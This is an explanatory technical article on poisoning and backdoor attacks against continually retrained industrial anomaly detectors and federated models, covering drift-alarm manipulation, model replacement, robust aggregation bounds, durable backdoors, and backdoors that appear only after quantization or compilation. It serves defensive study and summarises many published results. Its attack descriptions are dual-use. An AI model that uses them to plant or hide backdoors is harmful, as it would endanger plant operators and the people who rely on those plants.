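Many systems that learn from a stream of data use a drift detector to spot changes in the data and start retraining. The detector does not identify the cause of a change, which could be a worn part or an intruder.

### How a drift detector works

Most drift detectors compare a reference window of earlier readings with a recent window of the newest ones. The detector computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the two windows and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. The alarm may start retraining automatically or alert an engineer.

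Suppose the tank's drift detector tracks the gap between the reported level and the level calculated from the flow meters. The reference window holds 400 gaps that average zero, and the recent window holds 100 gaps that average 0.4 centimetres. In both windows the gaps vary with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A common statistic for comparing two averages is

z = (0.4 − 0) / (1 × √(1/400 + 1/100)) ≈ 3.6

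With a threshold of 3, the detector triggers retraining. A shift of 0.3 centimetres would give 2.7, so it would not raise an alarm. The formula treats the readings as independent, but successive readings from a tank are correlated, so a real plant would need a higher threshold or more widely spaced readings.

Other detectors track the model's error rate, which requires knowing the correct answers. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a common design with two alarm levels. At the lower level, the system starts storing recent data and training a replacement model on it in the background, and at the higher level it switches to the replacement. An attacker who times false readings to fall between the two alarms could supply much of the replacement's training data.

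### Why the readings alone cannot settle the cause

If an attacker can produce exactly the readings that a worn bearing or a new production recipe would produce, any test computed from those readings gives the same result in both cases, even if it uses a better statistic or a larger neural network.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of attack after the readings = odds before × P(readings | attack) / P(readings | wear)

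If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Engineers who believed that one such shift in 100 was an attack should still believe it after any amount of analysis. Inspecting the bearing could change that estimate. Suppose inspectors would find a sound bearing in 95 percent of attacks but in only 5 percent of cases of genuine wear. The ratio is then 19, and finding a sound bearing raises the probability of an attack from 1 to 16 percent. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to 78 percent. If one intruder can forge both checks, they are not independent and the second adds little.

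Control theory has a precise version of the argument. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied systems described by linear equations. In their framework, nobody can detect an attack if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, starting from a different state. Their model of a water network includes an equation for a storage tank with floor area A and level h:

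A × dh/dt = inflow − outflow

The equation limits how fast the level changes but doesn't determine the level itself. If the flows don't depend on the level, a sensor that always reads 20 centimetres too low gives the same readings as an accurate sensor in a tank with 20 centimetres less water.

A failing bearing usually changes vibration, temperature and motor current together, and a new recipe may change dozens of signals. An attacker who controls only the vibration sensor can't reproduce that pattern. Pasqualetti and Bullo's team found that attacks are much harder to hide from a monitor that models how the plant changes over time than from one that checks each moment separately. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the plant, so their limits on detection describe the worst case.

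When a level sensor loses calibration, only its own readings change, so an attacker who controls that sensor can imitate its ageing perfectly. Slow poisoning is therefore probably easiest to disguise as calibration drift. A technician can expose a false calibration shift by measuring the level with a separate gauge.

In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested how well 11 anomaly detectors catch adversarial disturbances in recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 channels and from the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 0.1 percent of readings, or about three a day for a detector that checks every 30 seconds. For disturbances of moderate severity, the table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

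| Disturbance | Classical statistics, real plant | Neural network, real plant | Classical statistics, simulator | Neural network, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100 percent | 10 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Related channels moved together, consistent with physics | 100 percent | 2 percent | 100 percent | 41 percent |
| Replay of old readings | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

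The simple methods detected sensor drift very well, but drift from normal ageing would presumably have set off the same alarm. Every type of detector missed replay, which is close to the perfect imitation in the argument because it reuses genuine old readings. The experiment didn't include retraining or tune its disturbances to evade any detector, so slow poisoning could do better against the classical methods than these figures imply.

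### Raising, hiding and misdirecting drift alarms

Korycki and Krawczyk describe how an attacker can exploit drift handling. By injecting false data while the plant is stable, the attacker can raise a drift alarm and make the model adapt to a change that never happened. False data injected during a real change can contradict the genuine readings and slow or misdirect the adaptation. False alarms also use up data labelers' time. For example, if engineers can inspect ten alarms a week and an attacker adds 40 false alarms to ten genuine ones, a random selection will include two genuine alarms on average.

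An attacker may also want to hide a change. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proves that some drifts escape common two-window detectors, no matter how good the statistic used to compare the windows. If a detector compares two adjacent one-day windows, a pattern that repeats every day appears equally in both. False readings between 2 and 3 a.m. every night would therefore cause no alarm once the pattern was established. The first night would still differ from the night before, so the attacker would have to introduce the pattern gradually.

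Tests on artificial data matched the theory almost perfectly. With two sliding windows of 100 samples, a repeating drift gave p-values mostly between 0.27 and 0.39. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed, so the detector found no convincing evidence of drift. A fixed reference window of 150 samples exposed the same drift, with p-values near zero. Running detectors with several window lengths therefore makes drift harder to hide. An operator can also choose a window length that filters out expected cycles. When Hinder and colleagues searched for a leak in water-pressure data, one-day windows picked out weekends, while one-week windows were unaffected by the weekly cycle and mainly picked out the leak.

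Korycki and Krawczyk measured the damage from false drift by poisoning 12 data streams, six artificial and six real. The real ones included laboratory sensor readings and IoT botnet traffic, but none came from an industrial plant. In one attack, they gave 5 to 25 percent of the samples wrong labels. Five existing drift detectors kept the classifier's accuracy acceptable at 5 and 10 percent, but at higher rates accuracy often fell close to that of random guessing.

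The other attack inserted between 10 and 100 blocks of 250 artificial samples, with each block forming a consistent false pattern. Even 100 blocks made up only 2.5 percent of the shortest stream, yet with enough blocks, accuracy fell below random guessing under all five detectors. Evidently, a small amount of consistent false data can do more harm than a large amount of scattered error.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector learns to reconstruct recent data and monitors its reconstruction error for changes in trend. It gives extreme samples less weight in training and switches off inputs that look corrupted. It did best on all 12 streams under both attacks, including when only 5 to 30 percent of the samples had labels. The accuracy plots are the safest evidence for this, because the paper defines its robustness score as a loss but treats higher scores as better.

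Korycki and Krawczyk's design assumes that real drift becomes steadily more common in the stream, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data. But an attacker who controls a tank's only level sensor can falsify every reading and increase the error steadily, as real drift would.

In *Learn to Adapt*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) motivate their method with the example of an attacker who changes industrial sensor readings slowly enough to avoid alarms in both an intrusion detector and its drift detector. Their method learns a representation that groups similar samples, and flags a new sample as drifted if it lies too far from the average of every known group. They tested it on general network traffic and web-domain data, but not on the industrial example.

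To simulate natural drift, the team left some classes out of training and checked whether the method flagged them as new. With two classes missing from the network data, it had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the best competing method. With four missing, the scores were 0.81 and 0.70. When they made 20 percent of the instances adversarial, the method remained stable while the competing methods' accuracy fell steeply. This is encouraging for network monitoring, but the test didn't include the slow manipulation of a sensor that the paper describes.

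A drift detector can select an attacker's poisoned samples for retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies malware classifiers that retrain on the samples their drift detector ranks as most unusual. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger. People correctly label them as harmless, and the retrained classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software.

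The backdoor usually worked against the classifier, but malware carrying the trigger also had to evade the drift detector. Adding more poisoned samples sometimes made evasion less likely, because some retrained detectors placed triggered samples far from ordinary harmless ones. The experiment favoured the attacker by assuming that every sample added in retraining was poisoned. Still, it shows that checking labels doesn't stop an attack that uses only correctly labelled samples.

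### Evidence from outside the suspect readings

To tell wear from manipulation, an engineer needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. The table compares five sources of such evidence, whose costs and weaknesses depend heavily on the plant.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main cost | When an attacker could forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and energy balances | Readings that conflict with flows, heat or power | Accurate meters and a model of the equipment | When they control all the related sensors, or make changes smaller than the meters' errors |
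| Redundant sensors from separate suppliers | A sensor that disagrees with others measuring the same thing | Extra equipment, calibration and spare parts | When they control a majority, or a gateway that all the readings pass through |
| Maintenance and production logs | A shift with no repair, new material or recipe to explain it | Staff time and consistent records | When they can edit the logs, or wait for a genuine event |
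| Delayed inspections | A healthy part behind readings that suggest wear, or a wrong label | Labour, downtime and waiting | When they can tamper with samples or results, or predict what inspectors will check |
| Deliberate test signals | Replayed readings that don't respond to the plant's current inputs | Slightly worse control and possible wear | When they can reproduce the response or alter live readings without removing it |

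A mass balance is best at catching large or sudden falsifications. If the tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and its inflow meter reads 1 percent high at one cubic metre a minute, the calculated level will be 3 centimetres too high after an hour and 72 centimetres too high after a day. Engineers therefore have to restart the calculation often. If they restart it every hour from the reported level and tolerate a 3-centimetre gap between the calculated and reported levels, an attacker who shifts the reported level by 1 centimetre an hour can move it 24 centimetres in a day. A float switch at a known height would limit the total shift because it doesn't depend on earlier readings.

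An energy balance works similarly. If the level sensor suggests that a pump has slowed but its motor draws the usual power, either the sensor or the pump needs checking. A leak or worn pump can also upset a balance, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack.

A digital twin, a model that runs alongside the plant, extends the idea to many sensors. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso, Khazrak and Homaei, 2026) compares the distribution of the twin's prediction errors with their distribution during normal operation. The method also tracks how errors in different sensors move together, so it can respond to false readings that stay within each sensor's normal range. However, slow poisoning may shift both the twin and the detector if engineers refit them on the same data.

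Redundant sensors can show which reading is false, not only that readings conflict. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues note in *Secure State Estimation* (2015) that if one of three noiseless sensors measuring the same quantity is false, the other two agree. With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is false. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) cites Fawzi and colleagues' general condition that identifying p attacked sensors requires enough sensors to determine the plant's state after any 2p are removed. If the gauges are identical, it takes three to identify one false gauge and five to identify two.

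*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) claims that recovery is sometimes possible even when an attacker controls more than half the sensors. It can't be possible with three identical gauges, because two that report the same false level look just like two accurate ones. Buying sensors from separate suppliers should make a shared flaw less likely, but it gives no protection if every reading passes through the same compromised gateway.

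Operators can use logs to explain a suspicious shift in the readings. In the Merck study, a supplier's move to another site caused an abrupt change in the data, and purchasing records would probably show when the supplier moved. But a matching entry proves only that the logged event happened, and an attacker can add a false shift on the same day. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) makes the related point that, in network attacks, a defence that waits to measure drift always reacts late to an adversary who chooses when the change happens.

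Inspections provide stronger evidence because they check the equipment or product directly, but they can come weeks after the model has retrained. If some inspections are chosen at random rather than triggered by the drift detector, an attacker cannot use up the whole inspection budget with false alarms.

Test signals are designed to detect replay attacks, which every detector in Blakely's study missed. *DynaMark* (2025), a study of machine-tool controllers, shows that if the attacker replays readings recorded under the same operating conditions, the usual statistical test can't distinguish them from normal ones. Dynamic watermarking adds a small secret variation to the control signal as a test and checks whether the readings respond.

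If the tank's pump has an adjustable speed, the controller could randomly choose to run it 5 percent faster or slower for ten minutes. The level would end up 2.5 centimetres higher or lower than it otherwise would. Ignoring noise, a replayed old recording has an even chance of matching one random change and about a one in 1,000 chance of matching ten. Larger changes make replay easier to detect but degrade control, as *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends the technique to controllers that rely on camera images, using a learned model to predict the response.

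Watermarking is less useful against slow poisoning, because an attacker who subtracts 20 centimetres from the live level reading leaves the 2.5-centimetre response intact. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved more generally that test signals do not help against the all-knowing attacker they model, who can design an undetectable attack without knowing the signal.

### When the trigger is a real operating condition

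These checks mostly test whether the readings are true, so they help little when a backdoor's trigger is a legitimate operating condition. In the earlier example, the trigger was night-time operation on the backup pump. Under that condition, the mass balance holds, the redundant sensors agree, the level responds to a test signal, and the log has a record of a technician switching the pumps.

The rarity of the condition an attacker chooses doesn't help much in detecting manipulation. Blakely divided the sodium loop's record into 2,796 segments and classed 96.4 percent as steady operation and 3.4 percent as transitions, with no start-ups, shutdowns or periods of trouble. A detector trained on such a record has few examples of unusual but legitimate states. It may raise an alarm whenever one occurs, and operators who get tired of these alarms may set it to ignore the condition the attacker chose.

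Physical checks can still catch what the backdoor is meant to hide. In the tank's overflow attack, the trigger is genuine but the level reading is falsely low, so a fixed mass-balance rule could raise the alarm that the backdoored detector suppresses. Such checks don't help if the backdoor makes a fault classifier mistake a real leak for a bearing failure, because every reading is true and only the classifier's answer is wrong. To find the error, engineers would need to inspect the equipment later or test the model under that condition.

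### Filtering data before training

A defense can also act earlier, when the poisoned examples arrive. The simplest filter rejects any reading that the current model classifies as abnormal, but this creates the self-retraining loop that slow poisoning exploits. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that such a filter also keeps the model from adapting to genuine changes. Letting the model label its own new data has a similar weakness. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites a malware detector that got worse as it retrained on its own unverified labels.

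A filter based on independent evidence is safer, but even one that removes most poisoned samples can leave enough to do harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new samples are poisoned, and the filter removes 90 percent of the poisoned samples and 5 percent of the genuine ones. That leaves 10 poisoned samples and 855 genuine ones, so the poison equals about 1.2 percent of the clean data. In Ozbek and colleagues' SWaT tests, adding randomly chosen attack samples equal to 1 percent of the clean data cut a nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.34.

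The choice of detector affects how good the filter must be. Like PCA, a support vector machine and two other simple methods lost little accuracy even when attack samples made up 10 percent of the data. A filter for extreme values would tend to miss attack samples close to the average of the normal data. In small amounts, these samples were often less harmful than random ones, but at 10 percent they severely damaged several detectors. Ozbek and colleagues didn't test a filter, and an attacker who knew how the filter worked could choose more harmful samples that still passed it.

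A plant can also quarantine new data until slower evidence, such as inspection results, arrives. At the Merck plant's rate of three or four batches a week, a four-week quarantine would keep the latest 12 to 16 batches out of training. That is a long delay for a model that its developers want to retrain every five batches, and predictions would probably be less accurate after a sudden change. Engineers could shorten the delay by releasing data early when a purchasing record explains a shift and a separate instrument confirms it, and holding only the unexplained shifts for inspection results.

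## Differences between devices and the problem of shared updates

Filtering new data requires access to the readings, but a federated server receives only model updates, so it has to filter those instead. An update from a plant with unusual equipment can look much like one from an attacker.

### One federated round

Suppose ten water plants share one anomaly detector. The server starts a round by sending the current model to every plant. Each plant trains its copy and sends back an update, the difference between the trained copy and the model it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. For a single parameter θ and updates u₁ to u_n, this last step is

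θ_new = θ_old + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n) / n

Every plant starts the next round with the new model, so an attacker who controls one plant doesn't have to break into the other nine. Suppose the backdoor needs θ to rise by 0.5. If the nine honest plants send 0 and the attacker sends +0.5, the average rises by only 0.05. If the attacker sends +5 instead, the average rises by the full 0.5, and all ten plants receive the backdoored detector. Researchers call this model replacement.

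To use the backdoor at another plant, the attacker still needs access to a sensor there, unless the trigger is an operating condition that occurs at every plant.

Some servers give more weight to plants that report more data, which an attacker can also exploit. If nine plants report 1,000 samples each and the attacker falsely reports 9,000, the attacker's update gets half the total weight. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoors, gives all clients equal weight for this reason. Other servers use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. This protects the plants' privacy but prevents the server from checking any single update.

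### Robust aggregation and the unusual plant

A server that can see individual updates can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values. The median takes the middle value for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. *Fairis* (2026) points out that all three assume malicious updates are outliers.

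Suppose eight of the ten plants send −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The ninth plant is honest but has a much larger pump, so training on its readings gives +5. The attacker controls the tenth and also sends +5.

| Rule | Change to the shared model | Effect on the two +5 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 1.00 | Both count in full |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.65 | One counts |
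| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | 0.05 | Neither counts |
| Median | 0.05 | Neither has more pull than any other value above the middle |
| Krum, allowing for one attacker | 0 | Neither counts |

In Krum, the squared distances from an update of 0 to its seven nearest neighbours total 0.12, while those from an update of +5 total about 147. If the server could exclude only the attacker, the nine honest updates would average 0.56. The median stays close to 0, so it blocks the attack but also ignores the honest plant with the large pump.

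The same thing happens in every later round, so the shared detector never learns how the large pump behaves and may keep raising false alarms at that plant. If the plant's staff respond by increasing the alarm threshold, they also make slow poisoning easier.

Studies of fairness in federated learning have found the same conflict. *FedPCA* (2025) compared clients that hold rare data with clients whose data carry wrong labels, and found that the shared model has a high loss on both. Giving more weight to rare data therefore also gives more weight to bad labels, and reducing the weight of bad labels also reduces the weight of rare data. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that fairness collapsed in a network intrusion detector that used the median, even though all clients had a similar mix of data. Its tests also added noise for privacy,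 so the median may not be the only cause.

With ten known plants, an engineer can ask the staff at the one with unusual updates whether it has a larger pump. This evidence is much harder to collect for thousands of devices. It also doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker could choose that plant precisely because its updates already look odd.

The attacker also doesn't have to send an outlier. Without the tenth plant, the median of the other nine updates is 0, so the attacker has moved it by 0.05. A shift that small matters little in one parameter, but small shifts can add up across the millions of parameters in a neural network. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related rule that averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to plant a backdoor that worked 99.8 percent of the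 time.

### A limit that no aggregation rule can beat

Part of the difficulty is that the server can't always tell from the updates alone whether an unusual value is an attack or an honest difference between plants. For example, nine plants might send 0 and one might send +5, when the operators know that exactly one plant is compromised. If the +5 is the attack, the honest average is 0. If the +5 is honest and the attacker is one of the plants sending 0, the honest average is about 0.56. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.28, which is off by 0.28 either way.

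In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) used a pair of indistinguishable cases like this to prove a general lower bound. Of n clients, an unknown f are malicious, with f less than half of n. They assume that the honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex, the bowl shape described earlier, with minimum curvature μ.

They also need a limit on how much the honest clients differ. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which tells the training software which way to move the parameters. Let g_i be the gradient at honest client i and g the average over all honest clients. At every setting of the parameters, the differences must satisfy

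average of |g_i − g|² ≤ G² + B² |g|²

G covers the differences that remain when the average gradient is zero. B covers differences that grow with the average gradient, as they can when some plants' losses are much steeper than others'. Let ε be the largest gap an algorithm allows between the honest clients' average loss and the lowest value it could have. An algorithm can guarantee a limit ε only if

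f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

In the example with nine zeros, if each plant has a loss of ½(θ − u_i)², then μ = 1 and B = 0. If the +5 comes from an honest plant, G² is 2.47. The formula then gives a minimum error of 0.039, which equals the extra loss from missing the right answer by 0.28.

The condition on f/n is often the more worrying part. It allows up to half the clients to be malicious when B is 0, but only a third when B is 1 and a tenth when B² is 8. In that last case, one compromised plant in ten is enough to remove any guarantee. Allouah and colleagues also analysed a robust form of training whose error matches the bound up to a constant factor, so a different rule could do only moderately better in the worst case.

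The bound concerns the average loss at honest plants, not the attack success rate. An effective backdoor barely changes that average, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a backdoor will work. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's convexity condition, but they are generally harder to train than models that do, so using them doesn't obviously avoid the problem.

Differences between clients' data also make the attacker's work harder. *DOPA* (2025) notes that these differences lead the clients' models to train along very different paths, so a trigger that suits one model may fail after the server combines the models. Its attack simulates many of these paths and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. With a single compromised client, the attack succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time in most tests on two image tasks against 12 defences.

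### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Honest updates dilute a federated backdoor once the attacker leaves, much as clean updates do in a model with a single owner. To resist this, Neurotoxin (2022) puts the backdoor in parameters that honest updates rarely change. In *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave malicious clients different combinations of a trigger's parts so that the shared model would learn a more complete pattern. Their attack still worked 58 percent of the time on traffic signs after 120 clean rounds, and 80 percent on CIFAR-10 photographs.

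Two attack papers from 2025 give almost opposite explanations for why some backdoors last. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPA* that earlier backdoors fade because the model learns them as a separate task, with features unlike those of any real class. Their attack trains the model to give triggered inputs nearly the same internal features as genuine examples of the target class. In the tank example, a triggered overflow would produce nearly the same internal features as a normal minute, as well as the same final answer. Honest plants keep training the model to recognize normal minutes, which could help preserve the backdoor.

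By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that earlier backdoors are too closely tied to the main task, so honest updates to that task disturb them. They choose a trigger that changes the model's output on a given input as much as possible. A penalty keeps the malicious update close to the shared model so that the server doesn't reject it for being too large.

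Both explanations could be partly right. A backdoor can last because honest training either reinforces the features it uses or leaves them unchanged. The same two possibilities came up in the single-owner experiments of Guo and colleagues and the toy example of a rarely used parameter. Neither 2025 paper compares its method directly with the other's, so it isn't clear which works better.

Zhu and colleagues report that their backdoor remained effective after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, compared with 100 to 200 for conventional attacks. This is more worrying because their attacker controls only one client for a limited number of rounds. However, they also search for noise that already pushes the shared model towards the target class, so the trigger may keep working partly through evasion, as with the triggers that Nguyen and colleagues tested on clean models.

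In BackFed's tests of IBA, an older attack with an optimized trigger, the trigger succeeded up to 60 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything.

### What common test conditions reveal

Researchers testing attacks choose their own numbers of clients, attackers and clean rounds, so their results are hard to compare. Dao and colleagues built BackFed to run many attacks and defences under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 clients with unequal data, 10 of them malicious, and the server picked 10 clients at random each round. Each round included one attacker on average, though about a third had none. The attack lasted 300 rounds, and 300 clean rounds followed.

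The table shows success rates averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of clean rounds for which its success rate stays above 50 percent. In the test with scaled updates, all the attackers take part in a single round and enlarge their updates, as in model replacement.

| Aggregation rule | Fixed trigger, repeated attack | Lifespan of that backdoor | Fixed trigger, one round of scaled updates | Optimized trigger (IBA), repeated attack |
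|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 58 percent | 263 rounds | 99 percent | 100 percent |
| Median | 60 percent | 6 rounds | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| Trimmed mean | 83 percent | 20 rounds | 1 percent | 100 percent |
| Krum | 5 percent | 0 rounds | 76 percent | 100 percent |

The trimmed mean nearly eliminated the scaled attack but did worse than plain averaging against the patient one, whose updates are not extreme. Krum showed the opposite pattern. It favours updates that are close to others, so several attackers who send similar scaled updates make one another's more likely to be chosen. The last column overstates how badly all four rules failed, because IBA's trigger partly worked even without a backdoor.

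Under the median, the backdoor peaked at 91 percent and disappeared within six rounds, while under averaging it peaked at 71 percent and lasted. The quick disappearance may be due to the median itself or to the server learning rate, which multiplies the combined update before the server adds it to the model. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate makes a backdoor both form and fade faster. If the median ran at a higher rate than averaging did, the rate could account for much of the difference.

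BackFed also includes edge-case attacks, which use rare but natural inputs instead of an added pattern and are the closest match to a backdoor that responds to a rare operating condition. On handwritten characters grouped by writer, where clients naturally differ, the edge-case attack succeeded 97 percent of the time under Krum and 89 percent under the median. A method called RLR reduced the success rate to zero by reversing the change to any parameter that clients' updates push in conflicting directions. In the ten-plant example, however, RLR could push the shared model away from what the honest plant with the large pump needs.

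Dao and colleagues found problems with some claims about durable attacks. How well Neurotoxin and Chameleon, both designed to last, worked depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset. Clients with different data push the model in different directions, and their backdoor then overlaps more with parameters that honest clients change. Dao and colleagues also found that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data for poisoning and testing. Correcting a coding error in A3FL, an attack that optimizes its trigger, made it much less effective.

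Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, re-examined attacks that split a trigger among several clients. Earlier papers had reported that splitting makes backdoors stronger and longer-lasting, but they compared several attackers holding pieces with one attacker holding the whole trigger. None of the 19 studies reviewed tested the same number of attackers each holding the whole trigger. Twelve also reported no clean rounds after the attack, so they didn't measure how long the backdoor lasts once the attack stops.

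The team made the missing comparison in 875 training runs on image tasks, testing the effects of adding attackers and splitting the trigger separately. Adding attackers raised the attack's success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally. In one setting, a single attacker who sent four poisoned updates came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers who sent one each.

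The number of poisoned updates therefore matters most. This makes a vendor that manages gateways at many industrial plants a particularly attractive target, because one intrusion could provide dozens of malicious clients. In the review's tests, models trained on pieces of a trigger also usually responded to a single piece almost as well as to the whole. A defender who tests only the whole trigger could miss that a single piece also works.

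Fenaux and colleagues tested seven defences against an extremely strong attacker, which knows the defence and receives every honest update before sending its own. The attacker broke all seven, using between one and four of 20 clients. Rules that reject outliers missed small changes, and clean-up training on trusted data failed to remove large ones.

Combining the two kinds of defence helped, and three combinations resisted the attacker even when eight of the 20 clients were malicious, whether the clients had equal or unequal data. The clean-up requires the server to hold a trusted dataset equal to 4 percent of the training data, which the plants' privacy rules may not allow. When clients had equal data, the defended models' accuracy on ordinary inputs was 75 to 80 percent, compared with about 85 percent for an undefended model under the same attack.

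"Undefeated" also has a limited meaning here, because Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as broken only if the attack succeeds at least half the time. Attacks on the three combinations still succeeded 14 to 36 percent of the time, well above the 5 percent threshold suggested earlier for a chemical plant. Two malicious clients broke the median-based rule with or without the same clean-up step. The attacks were designed against the outlier rule in each combination. Fenaux and colleagues argue that these attacks are also the best possible against the whole combination, but they didn't test one designed against both parts.

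### Federated models that never stop training

Very little research combines federated learning, backdoors and continuing updates. Work on continual learning across many devices, including the survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, mostly concerns accuracy and forgetting. The most direct study of backdoors is *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* by Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022). Despite the title, their goal is a model that works on current data, which they explicitly distinguish from continual learning. No published test appears to plant a federated backdoor in an industrial model and follow it through months of drift.

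Wang, Hayase and colleagues describe a problem they call backdoor leakage. Suppose three malicious clients take part in every round and a filter catches 90 percent of their updates. An average of 0.3 malicious updates still gets through each round, or 360 over 1,200 rounds, so a defence that looks strong in a short test may only delay the backdoor.

A test of eight existing defences on handwritten characters ran for 1,200 rounds, with 15 percent of clients malicious. The backdoor succeeded at least 98 percent of the time against every defence. The attackers sent poisoned updates throughout, so the test measured the effect of prolonged exposure rather than whether the backdoor survives after they leave.

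One of the eight, CRFL, limits the size of the model's parameters and adds random noise to them, which makes it possible to prove that a sufficiently small attack can't change the model's answer on a given input. The backdoor still succeeded 99 percent of the time. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only attacks below a stated size. Many small contributions over 1,200 rounds may add up to more than that.

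The shadow learning defence trains two models. The main model learns from every client, including the malicious ones, so it learns the backdoor. Whenever it gives the answer the attacker wants, the system uses the second model's answer instead. The server trains the second model from scratch on updates that pass a filter, and stops early, before the model can learn a backdoor that has few supporting examples. When the data change, the server starts training a new second model.

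Shadow learning cut the success rate to 0.7 percent in the same test. In a drift test, after 400 rounds, the team sharply reduced the number of examples of four of the ten digits. The system remained 99.7 percent accurate, and the attack succeeded about 1 percent of the time.

This design suits a fault classifier with many possible answers better than the tank's anomaly detector. An attacker targeting the tank wants the detector to output "normal", which is correct for almost every reading, so nearly all the outputs would come from the second model. Using the second model alone gave poor results in the drift test because it had too few examples of the digits that had become rare.

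Differences between clients also weakened the defence. When the team grouped the characters by who wrote them and gave the defence one overall summary from each client, the backdoor succeeded 57 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the share of malicious clients. The success rate fell to 3 to 11 percent when the defence received a separate summary for the attacker's target class, and to 1 to 5 percent when it received details of individual samples. Plants would have to reveal more about their data to get better protection.

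None of these tests used a method to reduce forgetting. If honest plants used EWC, their updates might dilute a backdoor more slowly. A compromised plant with a replay buffer could also keep producing poisoned updates after the attacker lost access. Both effects seem plausible, but the experiments with single learners can't show how strong they would be after a server combines updates from many plants.

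### When the device runs a different version of the model

Plants can also differ in hardware, so they may not run the same model even if the server sends them identical parameters. A small gateway often needs a quantized model, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. If the available values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.149 rounds to 0.1 and 0.151 rounds to 0.2. Most rounding errors are harmless, but an attacker who trains the original model can make many of them push the quantized model's answers in the same direction.

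*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reproduced an earlier attack of this kind on photographs. The attack's backdoor was inactive at full 32-bit precision, so testing only the server's version would not have revealed it, but it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after the network was converted to 8 bits. An ordinary backdoor in the same network succeeded 94.9 percent of the time at 32 bits.

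Compression can also interfere with tools that look for ordinary backdoors. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences at three levels of precision. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger, still worked on traffic signs but failed completely on CIFAR-10. Success on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on a plant's compressed detector.

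Even without deliberate compression, a model's answers can change when a compiler turns it into fast instructions for a particular chip, because the compiler may reorder the arithmetic. For example, if every result is rounded to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding the small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in three widely used compilers and found they were normally about one part in a million or less. The compiled and original versions always gave the same answer on 100 ordinary inputs per model. The team then built models that amplify the difference when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, it succeeded every time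 across six models and two kinds of hardware, although nobody had tampered with the compilers.

They also found triggers in 31 of 100 popular public models with no known attack. These triggers are less alarming than planted ones because the search began with inputs on which the model's top two answers were almost tied, so a tiny numerical change could switch the result. Such an input shows that the model is unstable there, but it doesn't give an attacker the same control as a backdoor designed in advance.

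None of these experiments used federated training or industrial data, and it isn't known whether such backdoors survive retraining. A backdoor that depends on precise rounding could easily break when retraining changes the parameters. But each update produces a new model that someone must compress and compile again, possibly differently for each type of gateway. The ten plants would need to test the compiled model on each type of device after every update, because passing a test on the server's copy doesn't show that the compiled versions are safe.

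## Finding and removing a backdoor while the model keeps learning

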